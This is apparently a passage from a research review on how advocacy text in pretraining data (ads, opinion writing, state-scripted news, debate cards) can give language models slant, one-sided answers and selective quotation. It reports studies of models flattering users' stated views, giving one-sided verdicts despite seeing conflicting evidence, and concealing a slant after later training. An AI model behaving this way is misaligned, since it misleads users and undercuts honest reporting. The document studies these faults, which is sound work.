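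A model can learn techniques from marketing copy that are rare in debate evidence, such as addressing the reader directly, turning a feature into a benefit and ending with a request to act. It can also learn to make claims without sources, because advertisements almost never include citations, while debaters risk being challenged if they leave them out.

### How much of the web is marketing

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, measured how much marketing a typical web corpus contains. They defined 24 formats, such as product page, news article and tutorial, and used a large Llama model to label sample pages by format. They then trained a much smaller model on these labels and used it to label a corpus of 200 billion tokens. The corpus came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, after software had removed obvious junk and duplicates.

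They then applied two quality filters separately and kept the highest-scoring pages, about 15% of the tokens, from each. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value. DCLM-fasttext looks for text resembling a reference collection that consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The shares below are percentages of tokens:

| Format | Before quality filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
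|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Spam and short ads | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Organisations' news and press releases | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Organisations' "About" pages | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Nonfiction writing, including editorials | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |

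After filtering, product pages, spam and ads together fall from 13.7% to between 4% and 5%. If press releases and "About" pages also count as promotion, the total falls from 18.8% to 8.6% with FineWeb-Edu and 5.1% with DCLM-fasttext. Neither filter specifically targets advertising, but both remove much of it because sales pages tend not to resemble lessons or conversations with a chatbot.

These figures are estimates of promotional text, with errors in both directions. The product category includes university course descriptions, which may be quite neutral, but it leaves out blog posts that earn their writers a commission on every sale, which count as blogs, and lists of the "ten best" mattresses, which count as lists. The small model also makes mistakes, and it agreed with the large one on about 92% of the pages where the large one was confident. A developer who kept more than 15% of the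 corpus would probably keep more advertising.

### What recent filters keep

Newer filters have explicit rules for advertising. In *TBDFILTERING*, a Google study, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash score pages from 0 to 5. Their general-purpose prompt gives 40% of the weight to language quality, 40% to knowledge and 20% to safety and reliability. It counts product descriptions as valuable if they list features or materials, because they can teach a model about objects and their properties. The prompt's example is a laptop described by its processor, memory and screen. Purely manipulative advertising with no information gets 0.

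The method groups similar documents, and Gemini scores a sample of up to 100 from each group. If a group's average score is high or low enough, the whole group is treated the same way. Otherwise, the method splits the group and samples again. Gemini evaluates less than 10% of the text this way, so how most advertisements are treated depends on the scores of other documents in their group.

The prompt has no criterion for one-sided argument. Its reliability rule excludes blatant misinformation and conspiracy theories, but a product page that gives ten accurate advantages and no disadvantages could score well on every criterion. The shopkeepers' brief and the librarian's summary of the bus-lane report could both score well too. Busa-Fekete and colleagues evaluated the filter by training small models and testing them on eight knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. Filtering improved the models'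 scores by about 1–5%, but none of the benchmarks measures whether a model argues fairly.

A filter can also change advertisements instead of removing them. In *RESCRAPER*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to extract the main text of a web page and then keep, edit, delete or rewrite it. Their rules delete pages that only promote a single business, but keep descriptions of books and products even when the wording is close to marketing. They also remove prices, "Add to Cart" buttons, discount codes and contact details from the remaining pages. When a promotional page that would otherwise be deleted contains useful information, the model learns to rewrite it as plain paragraphs that preserve the factual details.

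This makes the text cleaner, but readers can also tell from prices and order buttons that somebody is selling something. Suppose the bus company's website puts "Now 8% faster" beside its fares and a ticket button. After editing or rewriting, the corpus may contain only a neutral sentence stating that buses are 8% faster. A model that infers the writer's aims from the text, as Andreas argues language models do, then has less evidence of those aims. Yu and colleagues found that their method improved average scores on 22 tasks, but they did not test whether models trained on the rewritten pages adopted more of the sellers' claims.

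### Why opinion is hard to separate from reporting

Opinion writing includes newspaper editorials and columns, political blogs, and arguments in forums. Its writers want to change what the public thinks, or sometimes only to win an argument. They have fewer duties than lawyers. Newspapers generally promise to label opinion and correct factual errors, and defamation law restrains false factual claims that damage someone's reputation. But columnists don't have to mention the strongest evidence against their position, and most bloggers have no editor.

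Reporting and opinion share much of their content. A columnist who defends the bus lane quotes the same 8% and 5% figures as a reporter would, but the column is advocacy because the columnist judges the trade-off to be fair. A reporter can quote campaigners from only one side without offering any judgment. Many pages also mix reporting and opinion, but the classifier has to assign each page a single format.

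Wettig and colleagues' scheme puts editorials under nonfiction writing, with essays, profiles, obituaries and memoirs, rather than under news articles. The personal-blog category covers both experiences and opinions, so a holiday diary and a post campaigning against a bus lane get the same label. No format consists only of opinion, so the labels cannot show how much of the corpus is opinion.

Blogs, comment sections and nonfiction writing together make up 37.8% of the corpus before quality filtering, 34.3% after FineWeb-Edu and 49.4% after DCLM-fasttext. Both filters reduce the share of news articles. A filter that removes most advertisements can therefore raise the share of formats in which people argue.

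The topic labels allow a rough estimate of how much of this writing is political. If topic and format were independent, then:

P(politics and format) = P(politics) × P(format)

Politics makes up 7.9% of the corpus before filtering. If topic and format are independent, political pages in those three formats would make up about 0.079 × 0.378, or 3.0%, of the corpus. The same calculation gives 2.9% after filtering with FineWeb-Edu and 6.1% after DCLM-fasttext. Wettig and colleagues found that independence is a good approximation overall in the unfiltered corpus, but it may not hold for this combination or after filtering. The estimate also includes political memoirs and neutral essays, and it leaves out arguments about diets, schools or software.

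A format label does not show which side a writer takes or what the writer omits. Even identifying the format can depend on information outside the text. The small model's agreement with the large one fell from 91.8% to 88.9% without the page's web address. An address containing the word "opinion" might identify a column that has lost its heading, but pretraining text does not always come with its address.

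Some opinionated text appears alongside opposing views. In a forum thread, the reply is often directly under the argument. Kandpal and colleagues' collection includes debates from the British House of Commons since 1918, in which members answer one another in the same record. A model could learn from such text how people respond to objections, which a single column shows only if the columnist raises them.

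Opinion writing may also influence a model's answers to ordinary questions more than briefs do. If a model asked a question without context gives weight to everyone who writes about the subject, as the idealised account of pretraining suggests, many of those writers will be bloggers and forum members rather than lawyers.

### What the open corpora leave unknown

The developers of the leading models do not publish the full contents of their pretraining data. They may buy newspaper archives, whose columns may or may not be labelled as opinion. Woo and colleagues thought public briefs had probably entered the training data of the models they tested, but could not check. The Google filtering study used public datasets, so it does not establish which filters the company uses for its own products.

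Outsiders can learn a little about the makeup of a private training corpus. Wettig and colleagues cite a method that estimates the mixture from the corpus's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The method works because a tokenizer gives short codes to strings that were common in the text used to build it. This can help distinguish one language from another, or computer code from prose, but it is unlikely to separate editorials from news reports written in the same vocabulary.

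A genre's share of a corpus can also differ from its share in training, because developers repeat some sources and use only part of others. A few gigabytes of briefs repeated ten times could influence a model more than a much larger collection used once. Without the developers' records, outsiders cannot tell how much advocacy a leading model was trained on, or how much of that text still indicated who wrote it and why.

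## One-sided reasoning: when a model takes on the slant of its data

A model trained on campaigners' writing may come to favour their side, or it may learn only to present one side at a time, without preferring either. Most experiments measure which side a model takes, and few check whether its answers mention the other.

### Slant, one-sided argument and sycophancy

A single answer can be one-sided, but slant shows up only across many answers. Sycophancy depends on the user. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) defines it as shifting towards the user's stated view, whether or not that view is correct.

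Each fault can occur without the others, as three imaginary models show when users ask them about the bus lane:

| Behaviour | Slant | One-sided | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always approves of the lane, but reports the drivers' 5% and the engineers' doubt | Yes | No | No |
| Praises the lane in half its answers and condemns it in the rest, at random, and never mentions the other side | No | Yes | No |
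| Reports every finding, then agrees with whatever verdict the user hinted at | No | No | Yes |

The model in the middle row is the easiest to misjudge because its answers look balanced on average. If it chose its side by guessing what the user believed, it would be sycophantic as well as one-sided.

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) come close to testing for such a model. They send matched requests about opposed subjects, such as to criticise Christianity and to criticise Islam. A judge model then scores how similar the two answers are in rhetoric and how helpful each one is. Of the seven commercial and open models tested, Grok 4.1 Fast did best, with 47.4% for consistent rhetoric and 87.6% for helpfulness.

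Phan and colleagues expect a model that adopts the framing of every prompt to score well on helpfulness and badly on rhetoric. But their judge compares the two answers with each other, so a model that attacked both religions with equal force and left out as much from each answer might pass both tests.

### A worked example with two sources

Suppose two sources supply all of a model's text about bus lanes, and every text argues for one side only. Source A, a transport campaign, argues for the lanes in 95% of its texts and supplies 70% of the total. Source B, a drivers' club, argues for them in 5% of its texts and supplies the other 30%. If the model cannot tell the sources apart and reproduces the proportions in its data, then:

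P(for) = 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.68

The model argues for the lanes in 68% of its answers. With equal shares of text from each source, the figure would be 50% and the slant would disappear. Each answer would still argue only one side, because neither source contains an example of weighing both.

The slant of the answers also depends on how the developer runs the model. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, with more probable words picked more often. If this model always gave its most probable answer instead, it would argue for the lanes every time, even though the majority for them in the data is only 68%.

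Now suppose the model can partly tell the sources apart. A user asks about the lanes in the language of the transport campaign, which makes source A 90% likely. The probability of an answer in favour is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 86%. If the user sounds like the drivers' club, it is 14%. Equal shares of the two sources in the training data would not prevent this shift. The model appears to be flattering its users, but it has learned nothing about pleasing anyone and is only continuing the kind of text in the prompt.

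### From slanted data to slanted answers

People often take it for granted that slanted data causes slanted models. The argument needs four premises:

1. The text about an issue favours one side.
2. Training makes the model reproduce that imbalance when it writes about the issue.
3. An ordinary question does not point to one kind of writer, so the answer reflects the imbalance in the text as a whole.
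4. Later training leaves the imbalance in place.

If all four premises hold, the model's ordinary answers will favour the side that dominates the text. The second premise, assumed in the mixture example, is an empirical claim. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) reported an early test of it in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six corpora, one each of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news outlets and from the discussion site Reddit. They then measured each model's agreement with the 62 statements of the political compass test, which gives a social and an economic score from −10 to 10.

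Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. In the largest reported shift, RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. The Reddit corpora changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, and the news corpora changed it by 0.64. Feng and colleagues also tried more partisan text and more passes through it, but this did not move the model to either extreme.

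The slant carried over into a task that requires judgment. When Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa to detect misinformation, the left-leaning ones were stricter with claims from right-leaning outlets and more lenient with those from left-leaning ones. The right-leaning versions did the opposite. An advocate similarly checks the other side's claims harder than his own.

The versions started from the same model and differed only in the added text, so the experiment supports a causal link for these models. But both models are tiny by current standards, and critics of the political compass test say its statements are vague and its scoring is unclear.

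### Which way the training text leans

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines whether real corpora favour one side, using samples of the training data of three families of open models: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. In the revised version, two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average, 5.4% of the documents in the pretraining corpora were labelled left- or right-leaning, compared with 2.46% in the datasets for later training.

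Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset studied. The ratio ranged from 1.66 to 2.55 in the pretraining corpora and reached 6.29 in OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning data. The true ratios may be higher, because the labelling models missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in validation tests.

An overall lean to the left says little about any one issue, so Ceron and colleagues also computed a stance score for each of eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or tighter limits on migration. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, then:

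stance in the data = (S − O) / (S + O)

With 80 documents for a policy and 20 against it, the score is 0.6. A score of zero means only that equal numbers of documents take each side, and all of them could still be one-sided.

To measure the models' stances, they used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They put each statement to each model in 72 versions and sampled 30 answers to each version. Answers that favour a policy count as positive and answers that oppose it count as negative. A model's stance on the policy is the average of these, so it also runs from −1 to 1.

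Across the eight policies, the stances in the data and in the models had an average correlation of 0.88. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant. Ceron and colleagues say that the result is correlational and does not show that changing the data would change the model.

The estimates are imprecise because each correlation is based on only eight issues. For Falcon, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. A more serious problem is that the stances in the four pretraining corpora correlate with each other at 0.96 on average. If a model correlates at 0.88 with its own corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with another, the model must correlate with the other corpus at 0.71 or more, even if it was not trained on it. A high correlation therefore cannot show which text produced the stance.

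The correlation also depends on how the policies are named. For example, a corpus might have stances of 0.6 and 0.4 on two policies that the left supports, and −0.6 and −0.4 on two that it opposes. If a model scores 0.4, 0.6, −0.4 and −0.6 on them, the correlation is 0.92. Renaming the last two policies so that the left supports them too ("open migration" in place of "restrictive migration") reverses the signs of their scores, and the same opinions then give a correlation of −1. The figure of 0.88 may therefore show mainly that models and corpora take the same side on most issues. It need not mean that a stronger lean in the text goes with a stronger lean in the model.

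### An experiment with state-scripted news

A stronger test is to change a model's training data and see how the model changes. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports such an experiment as the third of its six studies. The experiment used two collections of Chinese text: about 531,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

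The first study searched CulturaX, an open training corpus of web pages, for copies of this text. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long runs of wording with the two collections, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so the web address would seldom identify the source of the wording for a model or a developer.

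The second study tested whether commercial models had seen such text. Waight and colleagues gave them the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

The training experiment used Llama 2 13b, an open model whose training data contained very little Chinese. The researchers continued pretraining separate copies on scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media about similar topics from the same years, and ordinary Chinese web pages. Each copy then received the same English fine-tuning so that it could answer questions. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 political prompts with those of a version that had only the fine-tuning, and chose the answer more favourable to the Chinese government.

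After extra training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new model was GPT-4o's choice almost 80% of the time, compared with about half if the extra text had made no difference. Unscripted state news moved the model in the same direction but less strongly, and web pages had a weaker effect still. The difference between scripted and unscripted news matters most, because it suggests that the government's wording had an effect beyond the choice of subject.

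When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered that it is. The model trained on unscripted news answered that it is not and described a hybrid system. The one trained on scripted news described China as a democracy.

This is good evidence for the second premise, and some evidence for the fourth, since the slant survived a round of fine-tuning. Waight and colleagues repeated the result with Llama 3.1. They also point out that the scripted news came last in training, and text from late in training probably has more influence. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of other words. The experiment didn't measure one-sidedness, because they used GPT-4o to judge which answer was more favourable, not whether either answer included opposing arguments.

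The remaining studies test for the effect in commercial models. In the fourth, GPT-3.5 answered the same questions about China in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants, who did not know which was which, rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. The fifth study found the same pattern with real users' questions. The sixth covered 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, and compared answers in that language with answers in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more the local-language answers tended to favour its government.

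These results count against the third premise, or at least limit it. A question in Chinese does point to one kind of writer, someone who writes in Chinese. But the gap between languages does not isolate the effect of government scripts, because people who write in Chinese without official direction may also be more favorable to China than people who write in English. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, and rest their case on all six together.

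Waight and colleagues repeated three of the studies with newer models and reported on a companion website that the main findings held. Every newer model gave more pro-government answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed far more of the state-media phrases than the older ones.

### How far state media resembles debate and legal advocacy

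A government script, like a lawyer's brief, is written to support a conclusion chosen in advance, but no opponent answers the script. OpenDebateEvidence contains cards from both sides, whereas a censored press publishes a great deal of text for one side, and censors remove much of the rest.

In the terms of the mixture example, state media resembles a corpus dominated by source A, so training on it should produce slant. Debate evidence has more comparable amounts of both sources, so it is more likely to produce a model that argues either side and never mentions the other. This is only a prediction, since neither Waight and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues trained a model on paired arguments from opposing sides.

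Waight and colleagues suggest that an institution will influence models most when it produces a lot of text, repeats its key phrases consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in the training data and mostly confined to one country. Debate cards meet the repetition condition, because teams copy the same cards again and again. But they are in English, so they compete with a huge amount of other text.

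The amount of competing text varies greatly by language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 118 million state media articles, released in October and drawn from open pretraining corpora. State media supplies 0.2–0.6% of the pages in English web crawls, but 7.8% in Belarusian and 17.8% in Uyghur. The term covers independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as government-controlled outlets, which account for about 59% of the Uyghur state media pages.

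Publishers can change the slant of a corpus by keeping their pages out of it. Among English-language pages from state media, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Most of the recent increase happened because independent outlets began to block web crawlers, while controlled ones mostly did not.

The articles about Crimea come closer to an adversarial setting. Russian outlets wrote that the peninsula "rejoined Russia", and Ukrainian ones that Russia annexed it. But the two sides address separate audiences, and no judge makes them answer each other. The English-language articles are also lopsided, with about 216,000 from controlled Russian outlets and 4,000 from Ukrainian ones. If a model's training treated them as one source, about 98% of the articles would give the Russian account.

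### What later training adds or removes

Evidence on the fourth premise conflicts. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven small open models before and after the training that turned them into chatbots. They described incidents between two countries to the models, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Before that training, six of the seven models were nearly neutral. Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, changed most clearly. It had no significant preference about China before the training, but afterwards it favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1.

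In six of the seven families, later training moved the model in the direction the developer's home region would suggest, with Western models shifting away from China and Chinese models towards it. But only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Bladon and Bent also accept that the pretrained models may have preferences that a forced choice between two countries does not reveal.

Other comparisons had similar results. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested three model families on American survey questions and found that later training introduced or greatly amplified their partisan pattern. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning roughly doubled the measured bias, and that each later stage added more. But it attributes one part of the bias, which it calls deep, largely to pretraining. Ceron and colleagues likewise found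 that OLMo 3 already leaned in the same directions after pretraining, though more weakly.

The title of Bladon and Bent's paper contrasts humans with data, but later training also uses data. The fine-tuning dataset was the most lopsided of those Ceron and colleagues examined. If a model acquires its slant from fine-tuning examples, slanted data is still the cause, and developers have far less text to check.

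Later training can also conceal a slant. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes an experiment that pushed a model's internal activity in a partisan direction as it wrote. The pretrained version produced partisan text, while the chatbot version kept writing balanced descriptions. The paper concludes that partisan structure remains inside the chatbot, citing an internal partisan score that moved equally in both versions. This is weak support, because the score's movement was calculated from the direction of the push alone, so it had to be equal. The balanced text is more informative and suggests that training can stop a model from expressing a slant in ordinary answers.

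### Do models change position when they meet opposing evidence?

A slant matters less if a model gives it up when it sees a good argument for the other side. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) tested nine models on controversial American issues, using arguments from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. They worded the questions neutrally and presented them with no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for each side.

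When shown no arguments, the models often took firm positions. In 39% of model-issue pairs, at least 95% of the answers took the same side. Seeing arguments changed their answers a good deal. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues, but it favoured removal in every answer when it saw only arguments for removal, and opposed it in 97% of answers when it saw only arguments against.

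Sometimes a single opposing argument changed most of a model's answers. When Llama 3.1 405B was given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, all of its answers opposed the law. When one argument for the law was included among them, only 6.7% did. The model cannot have been just counting arguments, but the experiment does not show whether it weighed them or returned to an opinion it already held. Occasionally, arguments pushed a model toward the opposite view. Arguments against banning TikTok made Llama 3.1 8B 12 percentage points more likely to support a ban.

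Li and colleagues ran a related test with state media, asking four models which country a disputed territory belongs to. The models answered more consistently across languages when given articles from every country claiming the territory than when given articles only from the country whose language the question was in. But with articles from every country, their answers were also less accurate, judged by agreement with Wikipedia.

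The arguments in *MILLSTONE* were real arguments. Bhalla and Gligorić tested what happens when a user adds only an opinion. They took questions such as whether video games make children smarter and added a remark like "It is certainly the case" or its opposite. Their score compares how often the model gives an answer when the user leans towards it and away from it:

S = log₁₀ [P(yes | user suggests yes) / P(yes | user suggests no)]

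A small constant added to both probabilities prevents division by zero. A score of zero means the user's opinion makes no difference, and a score of 0.3 means the model answers yes twice as often to a user who suggests yes. On debate questions, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 4B averaged about 0.65, or more than four times as often. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged slightly below zero, so it tended to contradict the user. Models generally deferred more to users who sounded more certain.

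The averages need careful interpretation because a model that never answers yes to a doubtful user can score almost 6 because of that constant. Mistral Large 3 scored 5.97 in one condition of a different task, which was to choose the better of two answers.

Telling the models not to be sycophantic worked unreliably and made Llama worse. Making each model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite helped more and brought most scores close to zero. Bhalla and Gligorić found that this did not make Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignore real evidence, but they did not run that check on the other models.

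Both tests make the model choose between two positions, and in *SWAY* the answer is a single word. The model has no room to mention a consideration on the other side. When someone asks only what the bus lane did, the model has to bring up the drivers' 5% unprompted. A model could do well on both tests without ever doing that.

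## Selective quotation: accurate words, misleading selection

Selective quotation means quoting a source's words accurately while leaving out context that changes what they support. For example, a model can quote the engineers word for word and still leave out the drivers' 5%. Checking the quotation against the source will not reveal the omission, because all the quoted words appear in the source.

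### What counts as selective quotation

It is easy to confuse selective quotation with other faults, and with ordinary quoting. Suppose five writers cite the engineers' bus-lane report:

| Practice | What the writer does | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Misquotation | Quotes the engineers as finding buses "18% faster" | Comparing the quotation with the report |
| Fabrication | Quotes a survey of cyclists that the engineers never carried out | Looking for the survey |
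| Unsupported claim | Says the lane reduced pollution, and quotes the 8% gain accurately | Comparing the claim with the quotation |
| Selective quotation | Says bus lanes cut travel times, and quotes only the 8% gain | Reading the rest of the findings |
| Legitimate excerpting | Says the lane made buses faster, and quotes only the 8% gain | Reading the rest, and finding nothing that weakens the claim |

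The last two writers use the same quotation, so whether it is selective depends on the claim it supports. It is clearly selective when the claim is "Bus lanes cut travel times." A reader who sees only the highlighted words can't tell that anyone's journey became longer, and would probably find the claim less convincing after reading about the drivers. The writer's motive makes no difference, which makes selective quotation easier to judge when the writer is a model.

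A borderline case is a passengers' newsletter that says "The bus lane is working" and quotes the 8%. The drivers' 5% counts against that claim if the city wanted shorter journeys for everyone, but not if it built the lane to speed up buses. Two careful readers could disagree about this case, just as they could about whether an argument is one-sided on van Laar's account.

Writers can do the same with statistics. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) discusses a conservative German newspaper's report that only half of those polled found the public broadcaster ARD's programmes balanced and that 22% thought they leaned left. The newspaper left out the 19% who thought they leaned conservative. Both published figures were correct, and only a reader who added them up would notice that more than a quarter of the answers were missing.

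### How debate cards could teach it

A debate card records a claim, a source and the debater's choice of words from that source. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict the highlighting from the tag and the full text. For each word t, the model gives a probability p that the debater highlighted it. The penalty for the passage is:

penalty = −Σ [yₜ log pₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − pₜ)]

Here y is 1 for a highlighted word and 0 for a skipped one. Every word about drivers on the bus-lane card has a y of 0, so the penalty falls as the model gives those words lower probabilities. Training therefore pushes the model to skip words about drivers when the tag is "Bus lanes cut travel times".

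Another team's card, tagged "Bus lanes slow drivers down", would reverse the labels. From many such cards, a model could learn the general rule of picking words that help the tag and skipping those that hurt it. The rule is the same for both sides, so balancing the cards would not weaken it.

Roush and Balaji trained models to predict underlining without giving them the tag, so the models could learn which words debaters tend to underline but not which words serve a particular claim. Roush and Balaji thought that a program that could select words for a particular claim would be extremely useful to debaters, because some evidence supports both sides and a debater would ideally read only the helpful parts aloud.

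What a model learns also depends on how the developer formats the cards. If the developer drops the highlighting and pretrains on whole cards, the model sees the tag followed by the entire excerpt, including the drivers and the engineers' doubt. That would teach it to quote at length. The cards can teach selective quotation only if the training text keeps the highlighting or contains just the words read aloud.

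Choosing quotations to support a claim is also a normal part of scholarship. *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025) sets a task in which a model reads a whole book and a critic's paragraph with its quotation removed, then picks up to five consecutive sentences from the book that best support the critic's claims. A model could learn this skill from honest critics without learning to mislead. The risk from debate cards is that they also reward selections that hide a qualification in the source.

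*Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) is the nearest experiment on learning to select evidence for an assigned conclusion, though it used reading-comprehension exams rather than advocacy text. For each question, Perez and colleagues assigned a model one of four possible answers, right or wrong, and trained it to predict which sentence in the passage would most raise a second model's confidence in that answer. People then saw the question, the four answers and that one sentence, without the rest of the passage.

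| Sentence shown | Chose the assigned answer when it was right | Chose it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 15.8% |
| Picked by people | 75.1% | 30.4% |
| Picked by the best trained model | 74.6% | 31.1% |

Quoting an accurate sentence from the passage roughly doubled the share of people who chose a given wrong answer. The model picked such sentences about as well as people did. Careful readers of the whole passage can answer almost 95% of such questions correctly, so the missing context mattered. But the exam's writers had designed the wrong answers to be plausible, and the model learned from another model's reactions. The experiment therefore does not show what a model would learn from debate cards.

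Perez and colleagues also had models compete, each selecting sentences from a passage to support a different answer. People could then answer accurately after reading only about a fifth of the passage. Selective quotation misled people much less when sentences were chosen for every answer.

### Could the same cards train a detector?

The strongest reason to doubt that cards would teach models to mislead is that the full text stays in view. A developer could use it to train a detector of misleading excerpts. Let s be a model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how well a text supports a claim. Then:

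gap = s(tag | highlighted words) − s(tag | full text)

If the highlighted words support "Bus lanes cut travel times" at 0.9 and the full text supports it at only 0.4, the gap is 0.5, and the detector flags the card. For the claim that buses became faster, both scores would be high and the gap close to zero. The debate datasets lack labels from judges or opponents, but the method doesn't need them. However, the model must account for the drivers' 5% when scoring the full text, and the method cannot detect anything that the debater left off the card.

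Research on news suggests that a detector needs context above all. *RCMN* (2026) tested models on misleading public messages, giving them limited context for each claim. The models could often infer how readers would interpret a message and what its author intended, but they were considerably less reliable at identifying how it misled, particularly when that depended on omitted information. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) found that misleading headlines usually stay on the article's topic but distort its perspective, and that correcting them often requires restoring missing context more than extensive rewriting. A detector that checked only whether a quotation was on topic would therefore miss many misleading quotations.

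Older detectors look for different signs. Song, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning*, trained a program to find headline quotations that change a speaker's meaning and match no quotation in the article. That definition excludes a headline that copies one sentence exactly and ignores the next. *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (2024) instead compares several articles about the same event and looks for important statements that one of them leaves out. That approach could catch a debater who stopped copying too soon, if somebody else had reported the missing paragraph. It can also wrongly flag an article that makes the same point in different words.

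*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a fact-checking system whose code rejects any quotation that is not a continuous run of words in the cited passage. An auditor must also confirm that it has checked the context and that the quotations cover the whole claim. The code would reject the spliced sentence on the biodiversity card but accept "bus journeys are 8% faster" on the bus-lane card. Only the auditor could object to the bus-lane card, and code cannot check the auditor's judgment.

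Even a good detector may not make a model quote fairly. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four models claims with evidence on both sides and allowed them to answer "conflicting". On 150 such claims from a fact-checking dataset, the models chose "supports" or "refutes" in 21% to 48% of cases, even though their instructions explained at length when to answer "conflicting" and included three worked examples. With a plainer prompt, the rates rose to 59% to 64%.

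One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. An earlier panel of three models answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

Xu then asked the four models, in a new conversation, whether the evidence contained both support and refutation, and required a quotation for each. This test worked reliably for two of them. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. In those cases, the models could find and quote both sides but had still given a one-sided verdict.

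This is evidence about selective verdicts rather than selective quotation. The models also picked a side at similar rates when the evidence was insufficient, so they may just be reluctant to withhold a verdict. Xu's figures depend on the dataset's labels for conflicting evidence, which nobody has independently confirmed. The result still gives some reason to doubt that a model able to detect misleading excerpts would stop producing them.

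### What tests of quotation measure

Most tests of quotation check accuracy. *Comparing and Modeling Argumentation in German Political Communication across Arenas* (Vikhrova, Kühling and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on copying out arguments about COVID-19 from speeches, committee meetings and press conferences. With the best of the eight prompts tried on each model, Gemma3 quoted unfaithfully 6% of the time and Phi4-mini 16%. A model that always quoted faithfully could still quote only passages that flatter one party.

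In the same study, the annotators found no argument in 406 of 490 press-conference contributions, but Gemma3 returned an empty list for only 164. Vikhrova and colleagues suggest that models learn to accept what an instruction presupposes, in this case that the text contains arguments. A model told to find words that support a claim might likewise find some in a source that does not support it.

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' quotations were accurate and whether they fully supported the models' claims. Fourteen models answered 222 questions using guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. A judge model then decided whether the quotations supported every point. Claude Opus 5 attached accurate quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but only 37.1% of its claims were fully supported.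 The highest rate of full support was 78.3%, from GPT-5 mini.

Most of the claims that failed added something the quotation did not cover. One claim recommended advising a patient about low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quotation did not mention the twelfth week. The missing evidence was usually available. When Zhang and colleagues looked for it in the sections Claude Opus 5 had read, the share of the model's claims with full support rose to 85.1%.

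Zhang and colleagues also changed one instruction, asking for a passage that supports every point in the claim instead of a short passage. Among claims with an accurate quotation, the share with full support rose for all fourteen models, by 11.3 percentage points on average, and quotations became 27% longer. Some of the rise may be chance, because the baseline was the first of three runs of the original prompt, and that run was almost two points below the average of the three on a closely related measure.

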